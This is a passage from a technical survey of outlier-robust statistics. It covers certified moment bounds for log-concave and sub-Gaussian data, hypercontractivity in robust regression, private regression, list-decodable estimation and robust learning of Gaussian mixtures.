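One possible route was the Poincaré inequality. In 1995, Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured that all log-concave distributions with identity covariance satisfy it with a σ that does not depend on the dimension. The best bound known in July 2026, from *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)* (Letwin, 2026), still allowed σ² to grow as √log d. The (same) paper also proves that the variance of XᵀMX is at most 8‖M‖² in any dimension. Setting M = vvᵀ, as before, certifies a fourth moment of at most 9‖v‖⁴. This bound is the best possible,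 because the exponential distribution's fourth central moment is 9. For higher moments, the Poincaré argument still depended on σ, so the certified bound on the m-th root of the m-th moment grew as (log d)^(1/4).

Storozhenko instead splits the distribution into sub-Gaussian pieces. Suppose X has a log-concave density p, and Y is X plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/T. Given Y, the density of X is proportional to p times a Gaussian density with variance 1/T, so it is strongly log-concave and hence sub-Gaussian. The 2024 theorem therefore provides a certificate for each piece. Averaging the pieces over Y gives back p. Stochastic localization, introduced by Ronen Eldan, does this splitting gradually, through many small random reweightings of the density.

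X equals the mean of its piece plus its deviation from that mean. The certificate for the piece bounds the m-th root of the deviation's m-th moment by order √(m/T), which is of order m if T is about 1/m. The mean needs a separate bound, because the means of the pieces spread out as T grows. If the reweighting is equally strong in every direction, this bound depends on the largest variance of a piece in any direction, which for some log-concave distributions grows with d before T reaches 1/m.

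Storozhenko avoids this by reweighting more strongly in directions where the current piece has less variance. The spread of the means along v then depends only on the pieces' variances along v. Letwin's inequality limits how much those variances fluctuate, and it has a fourth-degree certificate, which carries over to every higher even degree. For m ≥ 4, stopping at T = 1/(2m−4) gives the theorem. According to Storozhenko, GPT-6 Pro also produced a proof from a single prompt, and the published version uses a simpler reweighting that the model suggested.

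In the same month, Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) proved the conjecture itself in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, and credited ChatGPT with most of the arguments and ideas. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), concurrent work that also had substantial help from AI models, proved that σ² is at most 25. The Poincaré argument therefore now covers all log-concave distributions too, though it certifies a looser fourth-moment bound, 101 with σ² = 25 compared with Letwin's 9.

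For log-concave inliers, Storozhenko's theorem bounds the error in the mean by order mε^(1−1/m) in Mahalanobis norm, even if the covariance is unknown. With m close to log(1/ε), the error is of order ε log(1/ε), the best possible for log-concave distributions, but the sample size grows as d^(O(log(1/ε))), as in the sub-Gaussian case. The covariance estimate gives the variance in every direction to within a factor of 1±δ, with δ of order m²ε^(1−2/m).

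### When only one moment is bounded

Both theorems assume far more than a bound on a single moment. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, assume only that the q-th moment is at most B^q in every unit direction, for an even q. They prove that there is then a certificate for the same bound with B replaced by d^(1/4−1/(2q))·B. The extra factor is d^(1/8) for fourth moments and d^(1/6) for sixth moments. The simplest method, which uses the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from products of q/2 coordinates, has an extra factor of d^(1/4) for every q from 4 upwards.

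To prove this for q = 4 and B = 1, let M_v be the average of ⟨X, v⟩²XXᵀ for a unit vector v. The fourth moment along v equals vᵀM_v v, which is at most the Frobenius norm of M_v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each of the d eigenvalues of M_v is at most 1, so its Frobenius norm is at most √d. This bounds the fourth moment by √d instead of 1, and taking fourth roots gives the factor d^(1/8).

The Frobenius norm is useful because its square is a polynomial in v that needs only eigenvalue bounds, which always have certificates. It is the average of

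⟨X, v⟩²⟨X′, v⟩²⟨X, X′⟩²

over two independent draws X and X′. With X fixed, averaging over X′ gives a quadratic polynomial in v, which is at most ‖X‖²‖v‖². What remains is the average of ‖X‖²⟨X, v⟩², another quadratic polynomial, which is at most d‖v‖². The squared norm is thus at most d‖v‖⁴, with a certificate.

With fourth moments, the error in the mean is of order ε^(3/4)d^(1/8). This improves on √ε only when ε is below d^(−1/2). The table omits constants and compares the errors in 10,000 dimensions, where d^(1/8) is 3.16 and the threshold is 0.01.

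| Contamination rate ε | Bounded covariance: √ε | Bounded fourth moment: ε^(3/4)d^(1/8) | Certified fourth moment: ε^(3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.0056 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.0032 | 0.0010 |

At ε = 0.0001, the fourth-moment bound cuts the ordinary filter's error by a factor of about three, and a dimension-free certificate would cut it by a factor of ten. At 5% contamination (ε = 0.05), the ordinary filter has the better error bound. For any q above 2, the error ε^(1−1/q)d^(1/4−1/(2q)) falls below the ordinary filter's √ε exactly when ε is below d^(−1/2), so using higher moments does not change the threshold.

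These gains are theoretical for now. In 10,000 dimensions, Kothari and Steurer's sample-size formula gives about 8.5 billion points for a fourth-moment certificate, and solving the semidefinite program takes further computation. Hopkins and Tiegel also give a much faster way to bound the largest q-th moment of n points to within the same factor. It computes the moment along only 2n+d+1 directions: the coordinate axes, the directions of the data points and the top eigenvectors of n+1 matrices. But existing robust estimators need the bound as a sum-of-squares proof, and it is not known whether they can be adapted to use the faster check.

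## Hypercontractivity: moment bounds measured against the variance

Most of the moment bounds so far used one fixed limit for every direction, which suits data whose coordinates share a scale. But if one coordinate is an income in dollars and another is a blood-test result, a limit loose enough for the incomes leaves the adversary almost unrestricted in the blood test. Hypercontractivity avoids this by comparing the higher moments in each direction with the variance in that direction.

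A distribution with mean μ is hypercontractive up to an even order m, with constant C, if for every vector v and every even r up to m,

average of ⟨X−μ, v⟩^r ≤ (C × variance of ⟨X, v⟩)^(r/2).

Stretching or rotating the data changes both sides of the bound equally, so the constant C stays the same. For a Gaussian, the fourth moment is 3 times the squared variance in every direction, whatever the covariance.

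Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, extend the definition from linear functions of X to polynomials p(X) of higher degree. The average of p(X)^r must then be at most (C × average of p(X)²)^(r/2). Gaussians and independent coin flips satisfy this for every fixed degree, but C grows with the degree. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension and r = 4, the ratio of the average of p(X)⁴ to the square of the average of p(X)² rises from 3 when p(X) = X to 105/9, or about 11.7, when p(X) = X², because the average of X⁸ is 105 and the average of X⁴ is 3.

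Neither hypercontractivity nor sub-Gaussian tails implies the other, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give an example each way. A Gaussian with standard deviation 1,000 in one direction is hypercontractive, but it violates any sub-Gaussian bound whose scale is a small constant. A feature that equals 1 in a small fraction p of examples and 0 in the rest is sub-Gaussian because it is bounded, but its fourth central moment is about 1/p times its squared variance. The exact ratio is (1−3p+3p²)/(p(1−p)), which is 198 at p = 0.005.

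They also combine the two conditions by requiring that, in every direction, the m-th root of the m-th moment be at most of order √m standard deviations. This holds exactly when the data are sub-Gaussian after rescaling to identity covariance, so their theorem on certificates covers these distributions too.

### Features rarer than the contamination rate

Linear regression predicts a label y from inputs x with a linear function ⟨β, x⟩. Suppose one input equals 1 for the 0.5% of patients who carry some mutation, and the adversary controls 1% of the records. It can replace every carrier's record with a non-carrier's. The resulting data contain no information about the mutation's coefficient, so no method can tell whether it is zero or a million. A bound on the variance does not rule out this example, because the input's variance is only about 0.005.

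Hypercontractivity limits how rare a binary feature can be. If the fourth moment is at most 20 times the squared variance, the feature must be active in at least about 4.5% of the examples. Klivans and colleagues' fourth-moment guarantee therefore requires ε to be below a small constant times 1/C². This restriction matters in practice because datasets with indicators for uncommon words, diagnoses or product codes satisfy the condition only with a very large C.

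Klivans and colleagues construct a similar example with bounded labels and no noise. Draw a number a uniformly from [−1, 1]. In most examples, both inputs and the label equal a. In the remaining ε share, one input is a/√ε, while the other input and the label still equal a. The problem has two versions, one with the large values in the first input and the other with them in the second. An adversary who replaces the rare examples with ordinary ones makes the two versions identical. At ε = 0.01, every linear predictor then has a squared error of at least 15% of the labels' variance in at least one version, rising towards 20% as ε shrinks. With enough clean data, least squares would have no error in either version.

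Both inputs in this example have variance below 1, so bounded covariance is not enough for regression, although it is enough to estimate a mean with error √ε. Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, prove the same for the coefficients, whose error need not shrink as ε goes to zero, even without noise.

### Means and covariances at any scale

Suppose the inliers have mean zero and standard deviation σ along v. By Hölder's inequality, any ε fraction of them contributes at most √C·ε^(1−1/m)·σ to the mean along v and at most C·ε^(1−2/m)·σ² to the variance. Both bounds scale with the spread along v. When m = 2, the second bound is useless, because a rare feature present in only an ε fraction of the examples can account for nearly all of the variance.

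The same inequality shows that the covariance is identifiable. If two mean-zero hypercontractive distributions are within total variation distance ε, their variances along v differ by at most C·ε^(1−2/m) times the sum of the two variances. With a Gaussian's fourth moment (C = √3) and ε = 0.01, one variance can be at most 1.42 times the other, which limits how much an adversary can distort the apparent variance in any direction.

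When the moment bounds have certificates, Kothari and Steurer's semidefinite program reaches these rates in polynomial time. For inliers that meet the combined condition above, Diakonikolas and colleagues estimate the mean with error of order √m·ε^(1−1/m) in Mahalanobis norm. For the covariance, they match Kothari and Steurer's relative error δ, which is of order mε^(1−2/m) in every direction, or equivalently in relative spectral norm. Both guarantees require mε^(1−2/m) to be below a small constant, and neither depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that no earlier efficient algorithm achieved this for the whole class while tolerating a constant fraction of outliers.

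For example, suppose the standard deviation is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A fixed fourth-moment limit must be large enough for the wide direction. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, it guarantees an error of at most 3.2 units in both directions, which is 3.2 standard deviations in the narrow one. Hypercontractivity gives the same bound in the wide direction but lowers it to 0.032 units in the narrow one.

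If the analyst assumes only that the q-th moment is hypercontractive, the certified bound again grows with a power of the dimension. Hopkins and Tiegel obtain δ of order d^(1/2−1/q)·ε^(1−2/q) for the covariance. With fourth moments in 10,000 dimensions, this is 0.1 at ε = 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for a dimension-free certificate. The bound becomes meaningless once ε reaches d^(−1/2), which is 1% in this example.

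### What quadratic functions add

Hypercontractivity of linear functions cannot control the covariance error in Frobenius norm, again because of a rare feature. In Kothari and Steurer's counterexample, a fraction ε of the points has variance ε^(−2/m) in every direction. With m = 4, ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the squared length ‖X‖² is close to 10,000 for most points and close to 100,000 for 1% of them. Every linear function of X is hypercontractive, but the fourth central moment of ‖X‖² is about 98 times its squared variance. An adversary can delete the 1% of points with large ‖X‖², which hides their contribution to all 10,000 variances at once.

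Degree-two hypercontractivity rules this out because it applies to every quadratic function of X, including ‖X‖². After rescaling to identity covariance, the Frobenius error is the largest error, over matrices A of Frobenius norm 1, in estimating the mean of XᵀAX. If the r-th moments of quadratics are hypercontractive, Hölder's inequality limits the adversary's effect on each mean to order ε^(1−1/r) times the standard deviation of XᵀAX.

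That standard deviation must also be bounded. It is √2 for a Gaussian but can grow with the dimension for other distributions. One example is the equal mixture of two centred Gaussians with variances 0.5 and 1.5 in every direction. Its quadratic functions are hypercontractive, but an adversary with ε = 0.01 can change the proportions to 49:51. This raises the variance by 0.01 in each direction, which in 10,000 dimensions is a Frobenius error of 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that existing algorithms for the Frobenius norm need suitable bounds on the moments of degree-two polynomials.

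### Regression by fitting most of the data

Let the loss of a coefficient vector β be the average of (y − ⟨β, x⟩)² over the clean distribution, and let β* be the vector with the smallest loss. An obvious robust method is to run least squares on every subset of (1−ε)n examples and keep the best fit. This can fail if the outliers and some of the inliers lie close to a linear function that fits the remaining inliers badly.

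Klivans and colleagues prove that hypercontractive inputs prevent this. Suppose β fits a candidate sample well, and the candidate matches the clean sample on all but about an ε share of the examples.

1. On the examples that agree, the loss of β is at most its loss on the candidate.
2. On the others, Hölder's inequality bounds its loss by ε^(1−2/m) times the 2/m-th power of the m-th moment of its residuals, y − ⟨β, x⟩.
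3. Each residual is the residual of β* plus ⟨β*−β, x⟩. Hypercontractivity bounds the m-th moment of the added term by a power of its second moment, which is at most a constant times the combined losses of β and β*.

The clean loss of β now appears on both sides of the inequality, with a factor of order ε^(1−2/m) on the right. If that factor is small enough, solving for the loss gives an excess of order ε^(1−2/m). The third step fails when a feature is rare, because ⟨β*−β, x⟩ can be zero on almost all examples and very large on the rest.

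The algorithm replaces the search over subsets with a semidefinite program like the one for means, with β as an extra unknown. It finds a pseudoexpectation Ẽ that minimises the m/2-th power of the candidate's loss, and outputs Ẽ[β]. Because the squared loss is convex, the loss at an average of different values of β is at most the average of their losses. This was the first polynomial-time algorithm for regression that tolerates arbitrary corruption of both inputs and labels. Its only assumption about the labels is a bound on their size. If the clean labels are an exact linear function of the inputs, the loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

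### What independent noise adds

Bakshi and Prasad reduced the error with two further facts about β*. The first holds for any distribution: the average of x(y − ⟨β*, x⟩) is zero, because otherwise a small change to β* would lower the loss. Now compare two distributions within total variation distance ε, whose best coefficients are β₁ and β₂. Since this average vanishes for both, β₁ and β₂ can differ only because of the ε share on which the distributions differ. Along a direction v, Hölder's inequality bounds the effect of that share by

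ε^(1−1/m) × (average of ⟨v, x⟩^m × residual^m)^(1/m).

The second fact concerns the noise, y − ⟨β*, x⟩. If the noise is independent of the inputs, the m-th moment of their product is the product of their m-th moments, and hypercontractivity of the inputs and of the noise bounds each factor in terms of a standard deviation. The error in β, with each direction weighted by the spread of the inputs there, is then of order ε^(1−1/m) times the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise can depend on the inputs, bounded m-th moments of each control only the m/2-th moment of their product, and the error rises to order ε^(1−2/m).

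The proof does not require full independence. Bakshi and Prasad assume "negatively correlated moments", meaning that for every r up to m, the average of ⟨v, x⟩^r × noise^r is at most a constant times the product of the separate averages. This can fail when large errors accompany large inputs, for instance if spending is harder to predict for people with high incomes. Their program includes this condition, the zero average and hypercontractivity as explicit constraints. The inputs must be certifiably hypercontractive, but the condition on the noise needs no certificate.

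The excess loss equals the square of the weighted error in β, so its exponents are twice as large. The table gives the excess loss for hypercontractive noise at ε = 0.01, as a fraction of the loss of β* and with constants omitted.

| Moments m | Klivans and colleagues: ε^(1−2/m) | Bakshi and Prasad, arbitrary noise: ε^(2−4/m) | Bakshi and Prasad, independent noise: ε^(2−2/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
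| 6 | 0.046 | 0.0022 | 0.00046 |
| 8 | 0.032 | 0.0010 | 0.00032 |

Bakshi and Prasad prove that the rates in the last two columns are the best possible, even with two inputs. An earlier example from Klivans and colleagues, meant to show that an excess of order √ε is unavoidable with fourth moments, is not hypercontractive with a fixed constant. One of its inputs is another rare feature, almost zero except in a δ share of the examples, with δ of order ε, where it equals ±δ^(−1/4). That input's fourth moment is about 1/δ times its squared variance.

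The algorithm again needs a lot of data and computation, with a sample size that grows as (d log d)^(O(m)). Faster methods existed for fourth moments, but their excess loss was of order ε times the square of the condition number. *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) reduced the sample size and running time to nearly linear. According to Bakshi and Prasad, its error still depends on the condition number and scales as √ε even when the noise is independent.

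### Filtering the inputs before fitting

A much simpler method reaches the same error when the input covariance is known and the noise is independent. Huber regression limits the influence of wrong labels by applying the Huber loss to the residuals, but a single extreme input can still move the fit arbitrarily far. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, therefore run the filter for mean estimation on the inputs alone, then apply Huber regression to the remaining examples.

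In Huber regression, each example's contribution to the gradient with respect to β is, up to sign, its input times its clipped residual. Because the filter leaves no sizeable group of inputs far out in the same direction, the total contribution of the remaining outliers is limited.

For hypercontractive inputs with identity covariance, the error in β is of order ε^(1−1/m) times the scale of the noise, plus sampling error. This matches Bakshi and Prasad's rate without any certificate, and the required sample size is only about d log d instead of a power of d that grows with m. For Gaussian inputs, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε). If the covariance is unknown but every variance lies between 1/2 and 2, the error bound weakens to order √ε, as it does for means. So sum-of-squares methods are worth using mainly when the covariance is unknown or the noise depends on the inputs.

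Hypercontractivity is still needed even when the covariance is known to be the identity. Pensia and colleagues point out that without it, nonzero inputs could be so rare that a typical sample contains none.

### Private regression

Robust regression has also led to better algorithms for privacy. Differential privacy requires that replacing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor e^ρ, where a smaller ρ means stronger privacy. Robust estimators are a natural starting point because changing a few records barely changes their output.

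*Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) converts a robust sum-of-squares regression algorithm into a private one. The private algorithm scores each candidate β by roughly how many records would have to change before the robust algorithm accepted it, then picks a candidate at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the score rises. The paper assumes Gaussian inputs with unknown covariance, which are hypercontractive with the same constants for every covariance, and shows that samples of such inputs are certifiably hypercontractive.

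Anderson and colleagues first had to improve the robust algorithm. For Gaussian inputs, Bakshi and Prasad's method reaches an error of order ε log(1/ε) only when m is about log(1/ε), so its sample size grows faster than any fixed power of d. Anderson and colleagues achieve the same error in polynomial time by using resilience. Certifying resilience for the whole sample appears to be hard, so they avoid it by applying resilience only to the subsets of examples that the program's weights select.

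To reach an excess loss of α² when the noise has variance 1, for any α of at least about ε log(1/ε), the private algorithm needs about

d²/α² + d/(αρ) + d·log(R√L)/ρ

points, up to logarithmic factors. Here R bounds the length of β and L bounds the largest input variance. With d = 100, ε = 0.01, α = 0.046, ρ = 1 and R√L equal to a million, the first term is about 4.7 million and the two privacy terms together are about 3,600. Earlier efficient methods offered only a weaker form of privacy, and several needed more data as the condition number grew. Here the smallest variance does not affect the sample size at all.

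## Mixtures, and data in which most points are outliers

All the estimators so far need the inliers to be a majority. Some datasets, such as measurements of cells from a dozen tissues, have no majority. The usual model for such data is a mixture of k components, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1894. Each point comes from component i with probability w_i, the component's weight, and follows that component's distribution. Clustering a mixture means grouping the points by the component that produced them.

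When an analyst wants the mean of one component of a mixture, the points from all the other components are outliers. With ten equal components, 90% of the data are outliers even before an adversary corrupts any points. A method that can find the mean when inliers are a minority can therefore also help to cluster a mixture.

### A list instead of a single answer

Suppose the fraction of inliers, α = 1−ε, is at most one half. The adversary can add shifted copies of the inlier distribution until the data consist of 1/α identical, widely separated clusters. Nothing in the data distinguishes the real cluster, so any single estimate of the mean may be arbitrarily far off. An algorithm can still return a short list with one entry near the true mean, though in this example the list needs at least 1/α entries.

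When most points are outliers, list-decodable learning returns a short list of candidate answers instead of one. *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) compares this to error-correcting codes, where a decoder can return a few possible messages if there are too many errors to identify one. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant brought the idea to robust mean estimation in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). They also studied a variant that uses a small amount of trusted data to pick the right answer from the list.

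Under bounded covariance, a list of about 2/α entries is enough. If a set of points has variance at most 1 in every direction, the mean of any β fraction of the points is within 1/√β of the mean of the whole set, because otherwise that fraction alone would make the variance exceed 1. So if two such sets of equal size share a β fraction of their points, their means are within 2/√β of each other.

We call a set of αn data points plausible if its variance is at most 1 in every direction. We pick plausible sets one at a time, each with a mean more than 3/√α from all earlier means, until no such set remains. Any two of the chosen sets share less than a fraction 4α/9 of their points. If there were 2/α sets, their sizes would add up to 2n and their overlaps to at most 8n/9, so together they would cover more than n points, which is impossible. The list of means therefore has fewer than 2/α entries.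 The inliers themselves form a plausible set, so their mean is within 3/√α of some mean on the list. With α = 0.1, the list has fewer than 20 entries, and one of them is within 9.5 standard deviations of the inliers' mean.

This search takes exponential time, but Charikar and his co-authors reached an error of order 1/√α in polynomial time. Faster methods adapt the filter. An ordinary filter removes extreme points, but here those points may be the inliers. The multi-filter, which Diakonikolas and Kane describe for Gaussian inliers, can therefore also split the data into two overlapping parts and continue with both. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) extended this approach to inliers with bounded covariance.

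### What lighter tails add

When the inliers are Gaussian, a short list cannot guarantee an error below order √log(1/α). Suppose the data look like a single standard Gaussian centred at zero. A second Gaussian, centred at a distance somewhat below √(2 log(1/α)), has a density at most 1/α times that of the first over most of the second's mass. An α share of the data could therefore come from the second Gaussian, if a little extra mass is added in its far tail. In high dimensions, its centre could lie in far more directions than a short list can cover.

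The extra tail mass limits how many such Gaussians the data can contain, so a longer list can be more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that, for Gaussians with identity covariance, a list of e^(O(log²(1/α)/r²)) entries is enough to achieve error r in any dimension. Halving r raises this bound to the fourth power.

With certified moment bounds, the achievable error lies between 1/√α and √log(1/α). If a set's m-th moment is at most B^m in every direction, then by Hölder's inequality the mean of any β fraction of the set is within B·β^(−1/m) of the whole set's mean. The counting argument above then gives an error of order α^(−1/m) instead of α^(−1/2).

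The sum-of-squares program for means needs a change before it can use this. Its output Ẽ[μ′] averages over all plausible candidates, and for ten clusters that average may be a point between them that is close to none. Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019), in *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, describe a general remedy, which builds on earlier work on means:

1. Among all valid pseudoexpectations, choose the one that spreads the weights w_i most evenly over the data, by minimising the sum of the squares of Ẽ[w_i]. The inliers then receive at least an α share of the total weight, because otherwise moving some weight onto them would lower the sum.
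2. Pick a point i at random, with probability proportional to Ẽ[w_i].
3. Output Ẽ[w_i μ′]/Ẽ[w_i], which acts as the average of μ′ over the candidates that contain point i.
4. Repeat a number of times proportional to 1/α.

If point i is an inlier, the candidates that contain it typically overlap the true inliers enough for their means to be close.

Every sub-Gaussian distribution has certificates, so Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain an error of order √m·α^(−1/m) for all of them. The list has size of order 1/α, and the sample size grows as a power of d^m. At α = 0.01, ignoring constants, the error is 14 for m = 2, 6.3 for m = 4 and 5.0 for m = 8, while the limit √log(1/α) is 2.1.

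If only the q-th moment is bounded, Hopkins and Tiegel get an error of order d^(1/4−1/(2q))·α^(−2/q). In 10,000 dimensions with q = 8, this improves on an error of order 1/√α only when fewer than one point in a thousand is an inlier.

### From lists to clusters

To cluster a mixture, the analyst sets α to the smallest component weight. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) points out that every component is then an equally valid set of inliers, so the list must contain an entry near each component's mean. This requires no separation between the components. *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022) states that list-decoding can also recover the remaining clusters when outliers have destroyed several others.

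Assigning individual points to clusters does require the means to be separated, by about √log k for Gaussians with identity covariance. For example, with 100 components whose means are at least 7.4 standard deviations apart, only about 1% of the points lie nearer to a wrong mean than to their own. With k equal components and only a bound on the covariance, the list of candidate means already has error of order √k, so the true means must be at least that far apart for the method to work.

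Bounds on higher moments reduce the required separation. Suppose the k components have equal weights, means at least Δ apart and m-th moments of at most B^m. The program looks for n/k points whose m-th moment obeys the same bound. If two components each supply a share p of these points, the mean of each part is within B·p^(−1/m) of both its own component's mean and the whole subset's mean, so the two components' means are at most 4B·p^(−1/m) apart. When Δ is a large enough multiple of k^(1/m), at most one component can therefore supply more than a small fraction of 1/k of the points. The other k−1 components together supply few points, so nearly all of them come from a single component.

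Hopkins and Li made an argument of this kind efficient in 2017, and described the result as the first progress in more than 15 years on clustering separated spherical Gaussians. In the same month, *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) weakened the separation requirement for spherical Gaussians with unknown variances.

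The 2024 certificates extend the guarantee to any sub-Gaussian components. For every constant γ > 0, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues clusters components that are k^γ apart. It runs in time (nd)^(O(1/γ)) and uses a number of points that grows as a power of d^(1/γ). The contamination rate must be well below the smallest weight, so that the adversary cannot erase a cluster. The result was new even without outliers, and it went against a common belief that sub-Gaussian clusters would be harder to separate than Gaussian ones.

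When every component is a Gaussian with identity covariance, a smaller separation is enough. *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time* (2021) gives an algorithm that works with a separation only slightly above √log k.

### Clusters that differ in shape

Two Gaussians can have the same mean and still hardly overlap. This can happen when their variances differ slightly in many directions. In 10,000 dimensions, points with variance 1 in every direction have squared lengths of about 10,000 ± 141, while points with variance 1.1 have squared lengths of about 11,000 ± 156. This is called Frobenius separation, and one can detect it with a quadratic function such as the squared length.

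The other possibility is spectral separation, in which the components' variances differ by a large factor along some direction v. Suppose one component has zero variance along v and the other has variance 1. A candidate cluster that takes half its points from each has variance 0.5 along v and fourth moment 1.5. The ratio of the fourth moment to the squared variance is 6, only twice a Gaussian's, so the candidate is hypercontractive with a modest constant. Checking hypercontractivity therefore cannot determine whether these points form one cluster or two.

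The candidate does look wrong near the centre, where half its points have exactly the same value along v. Anti-concentration rules this out by requiring that, in every direction, the share of the mass within δ standard deviations of any value be at most of order δ. For a Gaussian and δ = 0.1, that share is at most 8%.

List-decodable regression also needs anti-concentration. Suppose the labels of an α share of the examples equal ⟨β, x⟩ exactly, and the other labels are arbitrary. Karmalkar and colleagues first consider the case where the analyst can divide the data into at most 1/α groups so that some linear function fits each group exactly. One group must contain at least an α share of the inliers. On those inliers, the group's coefficient vector β′ gives the same labels as β, so ⟨x, β−β′⟩ = 0. If no nonzero direction is orthogonal to an α share of the inliers, β′ must equal β.

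They also show that the condition is necessary. Let the inputs be d independent random bits and the label another independent random bit. The label equals the first input in half of the examples, and the inputs within that half are still uniformly random. The first input therefore predicts the label perfectly on half of the data, as does every other input on its own half, so the list needs d entries. Random bits satisfy all the upper bounds on moments in the earlier sections, but they violate this condition because each bit is zero half of the time.

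### Certifying that no band is crowded

An efficient algorithm needs a sum-of-squares proof of anti-concentration, but the indicator function for ⟨X, v⟩ lying within δ of zero is not a polynomial. Karmalkar and colleagues instead use a polynomial p that is close to 1 on this interval, so the average of p(⟨X, v⟩)² is at least about the share of points whose projections fall in it. A certified upper bound on this average therefore limits that share.

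For a standard Gaussian, the average depends only on the length of v. The bound therefore involves a polynomial in one variable, and every nonnegative polynomial in one variable has a sum-of-squares certificate. The degree of p is of order log²(1/δ)/δ², or about 530 at δ = 0.1, ignoring constants. For Gaussian inliers, the resulting regression algorithm takes time (d/α)^(O(1/α⁸)) at a fixed accuracy. At α = 0.1, the exponent is of order 100 million, so the result shows only that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed α.

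The argument relies on rotational symmetry, and until 2024 Gaussians and uniform distributions on balls or spheres were the only natural examples with anti-concentration certificates. *Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians* (Bakshi, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) extended the certificates to many distributions with bounded independent coordinates, such as the uniform distribution on a cube, and to uniform distributions on ℓp balls with p > 1. Linear transformations of all these distributions also have certificates.

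Their program searches directly for the direction v whose band contains the most sample points, using 0/1 weights to mark those points. They then prove that no pseudoexpectation can give the band too large a share. If v's weight is spread over many coordinates, ⟨X, v⟩ has nearly the moments of a Gaussian, and the earlier type of polynomial works. If a few coordinates dominate v, the proof reweights the pseudoexpectation. As in the sub-Gaussian theorem, duality then guarantees that a certificate exists.

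The same approach gives the first efficient algorithms for list-decodable regression and for clustering by shape with such non-Gaussian data. Clustering also requires quadratic functions of the data to be certifiably hypercontractive. In d dimensions it needs d^(O(log d)) points, which grows faster than any polynomial in d. Even ignoring constants, this is 1.6 billion points in 100 dimensions.

Real data may not satisfy certifiable anti-concentration. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2022), which studies problems such as estimating an object's position from sensor readings, found this condition much harder to satisfy in practice than certifiable hypercontractivity, particularly with low-degree polynomials. The condition still held in some practical problems.

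### Overlapping Gaussians

If the components overlap heavily, no method can determine which component produced a given point, but the mixture's parameters may still be identifiable. *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians* (2010) showed how to estimate them from clean data in polynomial time for any fixed number of components k. The method projects the data onto single directions and combines the results. But two components at total variation distance δ may be only about δ/√d apart along a random direction, so when the dimension d is large, a constant fraction of outliers can hide the difference completely.

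*Robustly Clustering a Mixture of Gaussians* (Jia and Vempala, 2019) gives a robust method for two well-separated Gaussians of arbitrary shape. *Robust Learning of Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kane, 2020) removes the separation condition for two components of equal weight. Later in 2020, two groups independently solved the robust learning problem for any fixed number of components k.

Bakshi, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020), in *Robustly Learning Mixtures of k Arbitrary Gaussians*, proceed in four steps:

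1. *Split.* As long as two components hardly overlap, divide the data into groups so that each component falls almost entirely into one group. This step uses sum-of-squares proofs of anti-concentration and hypercontractivity.
2. *Rescale.* Within each group, all components now overlap noticeably. Estimate the group's overall mean and covariance robustly and rescale the covariance to the identity. Every component's covariance Σ_i is then within a bounded Frobenius distance of the identity.
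3. *Decompose.* Estimate the group's fourth moments robustly, and extract a list of possible means and covariances from them.
4. *Select.* Build a mixture from each combination of candidates, and use fresh data to choose one.

The third step is easiest to see when all the means are zero. After subtracting a Gaussian's own fourth moments, a component with A = Σ_i − I contributes a four-index table with entries proportional to

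A_ab·A_ce + A_ac·A_be + A_ae·A_bc.

The algorithm multiplies each entry by x_c·y_e for two random vectors x and y, and sums over c and e. The first term becomes a multiple of A, and the other two become the rank-one matrices (Ax)(Ay)ᵀ and (Ay)(Ax)ᵀ. A suitable combination of k such operations cancels all components but one, leaving that component's A with a small error plus a matrix of rank O(k²). The remaining uncertainty therefore lies in a few directions, which the algorithm can search.

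The algorithm uses d^(O(k)) points, times a power of 1/ε, and for fixed k it runs in time polynomial in that number. There is evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid an exponent that grows with k. The total variation distance between the output and the true mixture is at most of order ε^(c_k), where c_k > 0 depends only on k. This guarantee can be weak. If c_k were 0.1, for example, 1% contamination would allow an error of 0.63, ignoring constants.

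Liu and Moitra (2020), in *Settling the Robust Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*, also begin by splitting the data but solve for the parameters differently. In one dimension, they encode a mixture with means μ_i and variances 1+s_i as the function

F(y) = Σ w_i e^(μ_i y + s_i y²/2).

Differentiating F and subtracting (μ_i + s_i y)F removes component i's exponential. Repeating this, with adjustments, isolates a single component. Applying these operations to the true mixture and a hypothetical one shows that if their parameters differ, some moment of bounded order differs by an amount that does not depend on the dimension. The proof fits the sum-of-squares framework, so it also gives an algorithm.

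| | Liu and Moitra | Bakshi, Diakonikolas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weight | bounded below in terms of k; later a power of ε | no condition |
| Distance between components | a constant; later a power of ε | no condition |
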